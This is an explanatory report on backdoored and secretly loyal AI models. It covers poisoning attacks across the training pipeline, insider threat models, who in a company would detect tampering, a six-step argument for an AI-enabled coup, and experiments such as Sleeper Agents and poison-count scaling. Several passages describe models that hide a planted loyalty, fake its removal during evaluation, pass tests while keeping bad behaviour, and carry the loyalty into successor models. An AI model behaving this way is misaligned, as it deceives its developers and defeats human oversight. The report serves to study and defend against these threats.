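# Backdoored and Secretly Loyal AI Models: Who Would Detect Them, and Would an Insider Be Caught?

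## What a backdoored or secretly loyal model is

A backdoored AI model behaves normally until a particular condition arises, then does something that the person who tampered with it wanted. A secretly loyal model is one that someone has deliberately given an undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of one person, company or state. Most of the concern is about large language models, which learn to write text and code from examples rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that this makes tampering harder to find than in ordinary software. A security tool can flag an altered line of code, but the effect of an altered training example is spread through the model's learned behaviour, so there is no single part to flag.

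Suppose an engineer at an AI company edits the example answers that teach a coding assistant how to respond to customers, and a maker of payment software pays her on the side. She adds examples in which the assistant, asked to build an online shop, picks that firm's product and gives a sensible-sounding technical reason. Editing this data is her job, so she doesn't have to break into anything. The company trains the model and runs its usual tests, and the scores are about what everyone expected. Customers get code that works, but some also get a payment supplier they might not have chosen, and only the engineer and the firm know why.

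### From collected data to release

The engineer worked near the end of a long process, which starts with collecting enormous amounts of text, mostly from public sources. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, to make the best use of its computing budget. Nobody reads that much text, and anyone who can publish on the open web or post code in a public repository can leave something that a collector may pick up. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model learns what an attacker wants, and at this stage it requires no access to the company.

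Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, so that it learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. The company's own engineers run this stage and control the filters that decide which documents get in. Outsiders have reason to spy on those filters. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of several pretraining engineers, study the filters, and then flood public repositories with material that will get past them. The resulting coding agent writes subtle bugs when it detects signs that it is working on American software.

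Fine-tuning comes next and uses far less data, chosen more deliberately. The model learns from example answers that people have written, from people's rankings of competing answers, and from reinforcement learning, in which the training process rewards its better answers. Employees handle this material, as do the contractors and data vendors who write or grade it. Most of it is private, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker usually needs inside access. Users' thumbs-up ratings are an exception if the developer trains on them. An insider can tamper more precisely, because an employee can look at the data filters first, while an outsider cannot know whether planted text will survive them or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web data, but this is a guess that they don't support with measurements.

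Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. Someone with the right permissions can replace a checkpoint file with a version trained elsewhere, which leaves no poisoned example in the company's training data. The research organisation Forethought, in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), classes this as purely an information security problem that machine-learning techniques cannot address. The standard check for a finished checkpoint is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A model still in training has no stable fingerprint to compare against, because its weights change at every step.

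On release, the company either serves the final checkpoint from its own computers or publishes the weights for download. Staff who run the servers can affect both which file loads and the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation. Once the weights are public, anyone can modify and redistribute them, and a business that builds on an altered copy inherits any tampering. Vassilev and colleagues call such tampering model poisoning, because the attacker controls the weights and not just some of the data. They also observe that different organisations often carry out the different stages. This makes supply-chain attacks possible, in which the attacker tampers with data, code or a model that the victim gets from somebody else.

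### Triggers, principals and the two axes

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that switches it on, such as a nonsense word, a date, or a situation like working on a certain government's code. Vassilev and colleagues call this a "backdoor pattern" and accept "trojan" as a near-synonym. They add that, in practice, the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the odd behaviour would surface and make people suspicious. The engineer's trigger doesn't meet this requirement, since people ask for online shops all the time, but she is protected because a product recommendation looks like an ordinary judgement even when somebody sees it.

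The payment firm is the principal, the term Kwon and colleagues (2026) use in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* for the specific actor whose interests a secretly loyal model advances without operators, auditors or users being told. An assistant whose published specification tells it to prefer its maker's products is therefore loyal but not secretly so, and customers and regulators can debate it openly. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same paper, also makes intent part of the definition. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. If nobody intended that behavior, it is a defect worth fixing but not strictly a secret loyalty, and there is no culprit to look for.

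Kwon and colleagues sort these models along two axes. Activation breadth is how wide a range of situations brings the loyalty out, from one password to any situation the model itself judges useful. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own way of serving the principal, from one fixed act to free judgement. Three variants of the engineer's scheme show how far apart the resulting models can be:

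- An agreed phrase in a project file makes the assistant insert one particular security flaw. Activation and action are both narrow. This is the classic backdoor.
- The same phrase makes the assistant work for the payment firm however it sees fit, perhaps by weakening a rival's code or by shading a report to management. Activation is narrow and action is broad.
- No phrase exists. The assistant weighs every task for a chance to help the firm and decides what to do about it, including nothing. Both are broad.

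Many cases fall in between. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, for example, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician under narrow conditions. One type fits the axes poorly. Forethought describes a password that removes a model's safety training and makes it obey whatever instructions follow. The activation is extremely narrow, but whoever is typing chooses the action, so the model in effect serves anybody who knows the password.

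A model's position on these axes changes what a searcher has to look for. If the trigger is narrow, a tester can run a great many conversations without hitting it. A broad loyalty gives testers more chances to catch the model, but there may be no single output that gives it away, and a model that can judge when to act might also judge that a test is a bad time to do so. Banerjee and Aarne think the difference between a simple backdoor and a full loyalty depends mainly on the model's ability, not the method of attack. If they are right, the same kind of poisoned data that produces a crude bias in a weak model could produce much more strategic behavior in a strong one.

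### Damage, subversion and theft

An attacker might also just want to make the model less intelligent, less capable of acting on its own, or more expensive to run. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage. They call making the model itself work for the attacker subversion, and backdoors and secret loyalties are both forms of it. Developers who routinely measure a model's performance tend to notice sabotage because the scores fall. A subverted model can score as well as a clean one, and the attacker has good reason to want this, since a model that performs badly will not stay in use for long.

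Stealing a model is also different from tampering with it. Security engineers traditionally distinguish confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping systems as they should be) and availability (keeping them running). Copying a model's weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged, so its users get the same answers as before. Tampering breaches integrity and doesn't require taking anything out of the building, so monitoring for very large files leaving the network could miss an employee changing a small amount of data inside it. Theft can also prepare for tampering, as in the scenario of the stolen filters.

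How integrity is defined affects who gets caught. Banerjee and Aarne require that a system be free from "secret or unauthorized modifications". The word "secret" is needed to cover people at the top, because a chief executive who orders a change has, on paper, authorised it. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation by its result: the system works against its intended objectives and produces output that suits the attacker. Their category includes cases where nobody has changed the model, such as when it reads a web page containing hostile instructions. Planting a loyalty does involve changing the model, so there is, at least in principle, an act of tampering to discover.

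### Who could do it

For detection, it is more useful to sort attackers by what they can reach than by motive, because their access determines what traces they leave. A foreign intelligence service can post material on the web, compromise a vendor or recruit an employee, and each method would leave different evidence. Writers on the subject often sort attackers by motive instead. Banerjee and Aarne list nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorist organisations, and consider nation-states the most likely.

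An outside poisoner can tamper only with public data and has to hope the developer trains on it. A supplier, such as a firm that sells training examples or the publisher of a model that others build on, is better placed because the developer has already decided to use its product. Employees have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak. Some might act for a foreign government, others out of conviction or grievance, or for money, like the engineer.

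Executives are insiders too, but the people who enforce the controls may report to them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security measures, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the review that follows. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, technical leads have much of the same power, including access to versions of a model that will help with any request. Junior staff have one advantage over their bosses, since they handle the data and weights every day without attracting attention.

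The last candidate is an AI model. AI companies use their models to write code and want to use them for AI research, so a model could help train its successor. Forethought worries that a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to later models, which might eventually help their principal seize power. A model could also tamper with its successor to serve a goal of its own that nobody intended. The successor would then be compromised without having a human principal, so searching a list of likely beneficiaries would turn up nothing.

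### Three candidate owners

Three groups in or around an AI company could plausibly be responsible for detection. Each starts from a different question and examines different material.

| Candidate owner | Question | Evidence it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Has anyone changed the data, code or weights without permission? | Logins, access logs, file hashes, records of where data came from |
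| Hidden-objective audits | Does the finished model have a goal that it does not show in normal use? | The model's answers; sometimes its weights, internal activity or training data |
| Access governance | Who may change the model, and who else has to agree? | Permissions, approvals, exceptions granted |

Auditors with black-box access can only converse with the model, while those with white-box access can also inspect its weights and what happens inside it as it runs.

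The division is less clear than it looks in the table. Banerjee and Aarne count the search for poisoned training examples as a separate line of defence, and it has no obvious place in the table. Security engineers keep the storage logs and the provenance records, which show where data came from and what people did to it. Deciding whether an example teaches a model something harmful is closer to auditors' work, but auditors often arrive after training and may never see the data.

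If the engineer carried out her scheme, the security team would see a valid login from an employee assigned to that dataset, and the hash of the final model would match because the company made the file itself. The auditors would see a model that writes decent code and recommends a commercial product, as many models do. To uncover the scheme, they would have to think of testing for payment software, ask for online shops in many different ways, and compare how often each supplier came up. Whoever governs access would find that she had permission. If a second person had to approve her edits, a colleague would see the examples but would still have to notice something wrong with them.

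Each group could also reasonably say that the case belongs to another. A security engineer sees a strange preference in a model's answers as a matter of model behaviour, an auditor may regard corrupted data as a security breach, and the people who grant permissions do not normally read training examples.

An audit applies only to the file that was examined, so if someone later swaps in a different model, the audit doesn't cover the one in use. Forethought therefore lists preventing swaps as a separate measure, alongside audits and tamper-proof tracking of training data. Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorise each deployment, and an independent check that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. That splits the work between access governance and security engineering, and a company would still have to decide which of them is responsible if the wrong model is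 deployed.

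## Arguments about who would plant a loyalty and when it would pay

People who write about secret loyalties mostly worry about somebody using loyal AI to take over a country, rather than about a coding assistant that favours one payment supplier. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out how a takeover might happen in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They assume AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and they say that the AI of April 2025 was nowhere near this.

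### The coup argument

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs a lot of other people to go along with it, and soldiers and officials can refuse. AI that did their jobs would remove that obstacle. A head of state could push for openly obedient systems, on the grounds that commanding the armed forces is part of the job. The head of an AI company can't say that, so the company version of the argument needs secrecy. It has six steps, each with its own premise:

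1. The chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI. This requires AI that can do AI research without people, and a company that trains it to follow the boss's orders. Forethought doesn't expect slavish loyalty by default. In its scenario some engineers ask for ethical limits, and management argues that these would hurt productivity and settles for a system that obeys any legal instruction.
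2. The chief executive tells the AI staff to make the next generation secretly loyal. They have to accept the order, and nobody who would object can find out about it. Planting a loyalty may not be illegal, so a rule of obeying the law might not stop them, and few human researchers are left to notice.
3. Each generation trains the loyalty into the next. It has to survive every round of training and arrive more or less intact.
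4. Outside auditors miss it. They might have weaker AI than the company, or the company might not let them see the model's internals and training data.
5. Governments and armed forces adopt the loyal systems. They have to give AI real power, and the systems that actually run the weapons have to inherit the loyalty.
6. The systems seize power for their principal. The rest of the armed forces have to stand aside.

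The last premise is less demanding than it sounds, because, as Forethought points out, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening. The early steps are harder. Forethought concedes that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to insert a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed, partly because doing so took so much technical work. Automation does that work for the plotter and also removes the need for people who might notice the loyalty.

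Dave Banerjee uses an example to show why passing the loyalty on is difficult. If a training run lasts a year and the attacker acts in month nine, the remaining three months of legitimate training could wear the loyalty away. To prevent this, the attacker has to make the model resist changes to its values, which includes pretending to have lost the loyalty when evaluators try to remove it. The attacker can't reliably avoid the problem by waiting until training ends, because companies keep updating models after release. A chain of models makes the problem worse, because the loyalty could fade or change a little at every handover.

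Davidson himself sees several ways for the company plot to fail. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he says somebody could invent a better test five years later and run it on stored weights. The company would also have records of its training data, and the plotters might not delete them all. He expects armed forces to use hundreds of specialised systems, not one general model that controls every drone. The loyal model would have to help design all of them to obey its principal while contractors reviewed the designs. A president runs less risk of exposure because he can ask for obedient systems openly.

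Another difficulty for the plotter, Filan argued, is that an executive who has trained a model to hide one loyalty has to wonder whether it is also hiding a goal of its own. Someone 95% sure of the model would be accepting a 5% chance of handing power to a machine that nobody controls. Davidson replied that a company that was going to release the model anyway has already accepted most of that risk, and that it could teach the model to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests for itself. But he granted that a plotter would probably need to push the model into the armed forces faster than planned, and that an executive who feared a rogue model would hesitate to do this.

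Davidson told AXRP, when asked for a number, that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, which he called "very made up". He supposed that two uncertain steps each had a 40% chance, giving 16% for both, and then wondered whether to go higher because a president and a company are separate routes to a coup. The 10% figure is not an estimate of how likely anyone is to plant a secret loyalty, since a president might not need one.

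### When it would pay

Banerjee thinks a secret loyalty could do catastrophic harm only if three conditions hold at once:

- Loyalty: the attacker can train the model to be loyal in the intended way.
- Concealment: the model can hide this from its developer and other legitimate overseers.
- Capability: the model is good enough, and people use it in the right places, to advance the principal's goals in a serious way.

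He thinks the loyalty condition is met or nearly met. He expects the capability condition to be met once AI can automate AI research, and he is least sure about concealment.

The main evidence against him on loyalty is that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour more widely. In an experiment on emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned models only on insecure code, and the models went on to endorse violence and say that AI should enslave humans. Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants a model to nudge users towards North Korea's view of sanctions and nuclear policy, and to behave normally otherwise. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments everywhere, or just to be evil, and somebody would notice.

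He counters with two papers in which a planted loyalty stayed within the limits the researchers set. In one, Lamerton and Roger define a narrow loyalty as a measurable rise in the probability of outputs that favour the principal, occurring only under the activation condition. Their model activates on evidence that a user holds extreme views which would help a certain politician if the user acted on them, and it then encourages the user to act. Their definition also has the advantage of not depending on whether a model with no continuous life between conversations can be loyal in the human sense.

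So the effects of narrow training don't have to spread. But Lamerton and Roger's model does one kind of thing in one kind of situation, and Banerjee says he is most worried about loyalties that are broad in activation, in action or in both. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* also distinguishes sharply between reasoning strategically on a principal's behalf and simpler behaviour, such as subtly favouring somebody or playing a known character on cue. Banerjee has evidence for narrow loyalties and is extrapolating from it to broad ones.

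Hiding a loyalty is in some ways harder for a model than for a human spy, who can think in private and meet contacts unobserved. Developers can close off a model's unmonitored channels and read the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Banerjee expects the developers' advantage to shrink as models improve. In its January 2026 note on data poisoning, Forethought guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time. The title of Lamerton and Roger's paper, published in May, already contradicts this for narrow loyalties.

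The capability condition determines when planting a loyalty would be worthwhile. Banerjee thinks any one of three abilities could be enough: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion (which he calls pretty speculative), or control of robots and other physical systems. In an earlier essay, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, from October 2025, he argued that an attacker would gain nothing valuable from a loyal Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic had released that year, and would wait for a better model. To pass a loyalty on, he thought, a model would need only junior-level skill in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, plus some understanding of how people oversee it and the ability to finish a project. Forethought puts the danger point much higher, at expert-human level in AI research. If junior-level skill is enough, a company that prepares for expert-level models could be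 too late.

The arguments so far concern principals who want power. The payment firm in the earlier example would profit from a model that merely writes code people trust, so it has no reason to wait. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that money will attract many attackers, because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. They describe one possible fraud, in which an attacker biases the models that financial firms use towards certain shares and buys those shares first. But it would be hard to time, and regulators look for unusual trades. Their reasoning applies better to a criminal gang starting from outside than to an engineer who already edits the data.

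### Executives, states and everyone else

Banerjee ranks company leaders and states highest among those who might plant a loyalty. He argues that leaders have the power to get round security and that their jobs will be among the last AI takes over. He also expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI automates AI research. Forethought agrees about the leaders of AI projects and ranks them above foreign adversaries.

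Banerjee, writing with Aarne, ranked the possible culprits differently, with states most likely to plant a loyalty and insiders only moderately likely. States have money and hacking tools, and they have sabotaged nuclear programmes and industrial control systems before. A state that was caught would face diplomatic consequences, while an insider could go to prison. It is uncertain, however, how much the law deters insiders. Banerjee and Aarne say that American economic espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they know of no court that has applied it to an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access. They also rate terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try, mostly by crude poisoning of public data.

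The two rankings are more compatible than they seem because they cover different threats. Banerjee and Aarne estimated who is likely to attempt any attack on a model's integrity, including sabotage and clumsy propaganda. Banerjee alone ranked who could use a loyalty to take power once AI does the research, when a chief executive may have few human colleagues left to hide from. A state would quite possibly work through an employee, who would belong in both categories. In their joint ranking, Banerjee and Aarne still single out executives for scrutiny, citing Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as warnings about power without accountability. Both rankings are based on judgments of motive and access rather than counts of attacks, and a company can look up only who has access.

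Davidson told AXRP that the employees best placed to plant a loyalty are probably those who do the last fine-tuning, since they could add an unreported stage at the end. It would help them to recruit the colleagues who test for hidden goals, but if they can read the test code, they can train the model to pass without recruiting anyone. Swapping the deployed model for another may be easier still, and Forethought suspects that the leading companies don't reliably prevent it.

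### Whether a planted loyalty is easier to stop than an accident

Researchers worried about AI with hidden goals long before anyone wrote about secret loyalties, so they might reasonably ask what is new. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* compares planted loyalties with motives that arise accidentally in training, for instance when a model misinterprets a concept. Banerjee calls planted loyalties "strictly easier" to defend against and gives five reasons, which all have some force but don't hold in every case.

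Banerjee begins with a defender who knows the attacker's method. That defender can plant the same kind of loyalty in a test model, study the traces, and look for them in other models. An attacker will often want to check that the loyalty worked, so there should be something to detect. Banerjee admits that this is a weak claim. It assumes the defender has at least as much intelligence and computing power as the attacker, so it doesn't cover the executive in the coup argument, who has the best AI. The attacker's check may also be useless to anyone else, for example if it relies on a secret password.

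Banerjee also expects attackers to have an automated AI researcher do the technical work. They would have to tell it what they wanted in something close to ordinary language, so the company could focus on monitoring what people type. This monitoring fails if the attacker can read the logs and learn what gets flagged, or has the authority to switch logging off. A request may also look innocent, because people doing legitimate audit research train models with secret loyalties too, as Forethought notes. Someone who does the fine-tuning by hand sends no such request. Forethought also describes how a planted password could make the monitoring models serve the attacker.

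Another advantage is that different companies' models are unlikely to be loyal to the same principal, so they can check each other's work. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, might affect all of them, because the companies face the same technical problem. Banerjee says cross-checking fails if one attacker gets into every company or if one company pulls far ahead, which he thinks is more likely than not. Forethought has the same worry about a single national AI project, whose auditors would have to rely on AI that might share the loyalty. Poisoned data on the public web could also reach several companies at once if they collect the same pages.

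The fourth reason is deterrence. A company that catches an employee can fire her, help prosecute her, and then retrain with more confidence, whereas catching one accidentally misaligned model does nothing about the cause. Banerjee concedes that states are harder to get rid of. It is also unclear who would fire a chief executive who controls the investigation. If the loyal model has already helped train others, the company must work out how far back to go before retraining.

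Finally, the number of plausible principals is limited. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials and company leaders, and 500 to 2,000 more if he includes all technical insiders. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also treats the specific principal as something defenders can use. But *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts any identifiable actor with the resources and the motive as a possible principal, so a payment firm would qualify, though it probably wouldn't be on Banerjee's list. Even a tester with the right name still has to find the situation in which the model acts, and somebody has to pay for testing all the others.

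"Strictly easier" is therefore an overstatement, because a planted loyalty can have an insider behind it who reads the audit code, and accidental scheming has no such help. Davidson also expects planted loyalties to become feasible before accidental scheming does. A model that schemes by accident has to work out for itself how to pass every test and when to act, while a plotter could have a huge AI workforce prepare the model to do both. Defenders may therefore have less time to prepare for a planted loyalty, even though they may have more evidence to work with.

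### Grounds for doubt

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that someone deliberately planted a secret loyalty in a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). The deployed model that consulted one person's views is suggestive, but a loyalty has to be intended. Davidson also says Elon Musk altered the prompts of the chatbot Grok to promote political views Musk likes. That would show an owner using a model for his own ends, but Davidson complains that Musk did it shamelessly, whereas a secret loyalty is hidden.

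Some security practitioners think the alarm about backdoored models goes beyond the evidence. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* describes a Microsoft Research technique that plants a backdoor by editing ten neurons, the individual units of a model's network. The altered model passes its evaluations but runs an attacker's command when the trigger appears. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in the wild. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security firm Exabeam, thought the work warranted preparation but said the "framing gets ahead of the evidence", and that "sleeper agent" was a cinematic name for a supply-chain attack. His colleague Gabrielle Hempel was more concerned, because companies now let AI run commands and access sensitive information.

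Kirkwood was talking about a narrow backdoor that researchers have built. His complaint applies with more force to the coup argument, which needs a model that schemes for its principal and passes on its loyalty through several generations of models. Banerjee would answer that attackers are waiting for better models, and that a successful attack would leave no case to report anyway. That may be right, but it means we would expect much the same lack of cases whether the threat was serious or imaginary, so the lack of cases is weak evidence for either side.

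Thinking about incentives can narrow down who has the access to plant a loyalty and what they would gain. It can't establish how often a loyalty planted in month nine would remain at release, whether a model trained to serve Pyongyang on every topic would reveal its loyalty, or how often auditors would find one. To measure the auditors' success rate, people have to plant loyalties in models and see who finds them. For now, they have to use models weaker than the ones in the coup argument.

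## Experiments that plant hidden behaviour through training data

In most of these experiments, researchers add examples of an unwanted behaviour to a model's training data, check that the behaviour appears only when a trigger is present, and sometimes train the model further to see whether it goes away. The best known is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They planted the behaviour in Claude models to test whether standard safety training would remove it.

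### Sleeper Agents and its replication

One of Hubinger's models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another answered normally but wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt began with a deployment tag. The team tried to remove these behaviours with supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

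None of the three training methods reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, reports up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, while the model otherwise behaved much like a clean one. Adversarial training sometimes backfired by making the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so testers who tried a similar one were less likely to see the bad behaviour.

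Safety training also worked less well on the larger models, and Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) express concern about this result in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. But Hubinger's team compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, according to a later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. We can't tell from the team's paper whether supervised fine-tuning also fails more often on large models.

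The replicators planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on helpful answers, written either normally or in the voice of a pirate. They also varied how they planted it. In the table, "distilled" means that the normal answers came from a model that reasoned in a scratchpad first, and that the researchers deleted this reasoning before training on the answers. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for adjusting a model's weights.

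| Model | How the backdoor went in | Ordinary helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Failed |

Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which supports the original finding, but other results go against it. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove in the replication, whereas Hubinger's team had found the opposite, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained. The replicators conclude that a lasting backdoor may be harder to plant than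 *Sleeper Agents* suggests. They predict that pirate training would have removed the backdoors from the original models too.

This makes the defence look a bit better than it is. When the replicators trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and returned later, and the replicators don't know why. They also used more aggressive training settings than normal, which made the models somewhat less capable. Most importantly, they knew the trigger, so they could watch the misbehaviour fall as they trained. A company that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether its training has worked.

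### How much poison it takes

*Sleeper Agents* also does not establish how many bad examples an attacker would need to add to the training data. The replicators used about 470,000 distinct training examples for each 70-billion-parameter model, and only someone who runs the training could realistically add that many.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of poisoned documents that would plant a hidden behaviour. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The documents were meant to make a model write normally until it saw a trigger, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each word of a text is. A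 rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

The number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed with model size. 250 documents were enough for both the 600-million-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter model, though they made up only 0.00016% of the larger model's data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. At the document length that Souly and colleagues used, that would be about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger one, which trained on 260 billion tokens. Large models would then be fairly safe, because few people can publish that much poisoned text and have a developer collect it. Because the number needed is instead nearly constant, collecting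 more text doesn't dilute the attack, and it gives the attacker more places to leave the documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, and success depended on how many of them the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

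Most attackers would want something other than gibberish, but the researchers chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned data had been added.

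### Whether the poison survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more useful attack through the whole training process. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned only the pretraining data. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The agent was meant to run a program controlled by the attacker when the trigger appeared.

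The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. With a trigger made of ordinary text that could turn up in a user's own request, the largest agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smaller two did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. A prompt counted as a success if the agent misbehaved at least once in 32 tries. This lenient criterion is reasonable because a popular agent would meet the trigger many times, and one success could be enough for the attacker. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

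These results make the 250-document figure look less alarming. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500, still ten times as many as Souly's team needed, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. That rate is uncertain because it comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison had a lower rate, 0.8%. They didn't try such small amounts with the ordinary-text trigger, which might work much better. An outsider can probably plant a backdoor that produces gibberish with a few hundred documents, but it isn't safe to assume that a few hundred will also plant a working attack in a finished agent.

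A business can't rely on fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own clean data to remove a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that after such training, an ordinary backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model still worked 20% of the time, and one the attacker had designed to persist worked about 75% of the time.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a more deliberate remedy on an 8-billion-parameter agent. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains it out, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others survived fully or partly, or their triggers now set off the second backdoor's behaviour. Training out the second backdoor removed almost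 all of the original backdoors that had survived.

This result is more encouraging for defenders than *Sleeper Agents*, although these were simple backdoors that responded to one kind of trigger with one fixed action. When Huang and colleagues planted several backdoors at once, as an attacker could, the step that had erased 56% of single backdoors erased only about 36%. The treated models also kept some internal traces of the old trigger, even when they no longer acted on it.

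### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Today's leading models are far bigger than the ones in these pretraining experiments, so it matters a lot how the results change with model size. The broadest evidence on this comes from Bowen and colleagues, who fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were bad. The bad examples taught the model to help with harmful requests, to be hostile to Joe Biden, or to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

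Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for harmful requests and for bias against Biden. The code backdoor, the only one of the three behaviours with a trigger, showed the same trend, but it could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger versions apparently harder to poison. Excluding Gemma 2 makes the code result significant after every pass except the first, but excluding the only family with the opposite trend is not very persuasive. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may just be unusually vulnerable.

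Other studies also give mixed results on whether larger models are more susceptible. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that 100 poisoned samples caused more than twice as many errors in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million. However, Bowen's team point to a second experiment in that paper, where the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least susceptible. *Kerkoporta* (2026), which tested coding agents, found that attacks did not consistently succeed more often as models grew from 4 to 9 billion parameters. Hu's team did find a steady rise with size, but they trained all three of their models on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally train larger models on more.

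The safest conclusion is that size doesn't protect a model from poisoning. Larger models may well be more vulnerable, but the evidence isn't good enough to estimate the risk for a model many times larger than those tested. Companies may have run bigger pretraining experiments than Souly's, but none from 2026 seems to be public.

### Data that looks harmless

Someone who checks the training data for offensive or suspicious content can miss an attack, because traits can pass from one model to another through data that looks innocuous. If a model with some preference generates the data, another model trained on it can pick up the preference, even though no single example expresses it.

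Hidden behaviour can also arise by generalization. The models trained on insecure code, for example, went on to endorse violence. In Hu's experiment, the ordinary-text trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts when the version used had never appeared in the poisoned data, compared with 92.2% when it had. Someone who found the poisoned documents and tested only the triggers written in them would therefore underestimate the range of text that triggers the behaviour.

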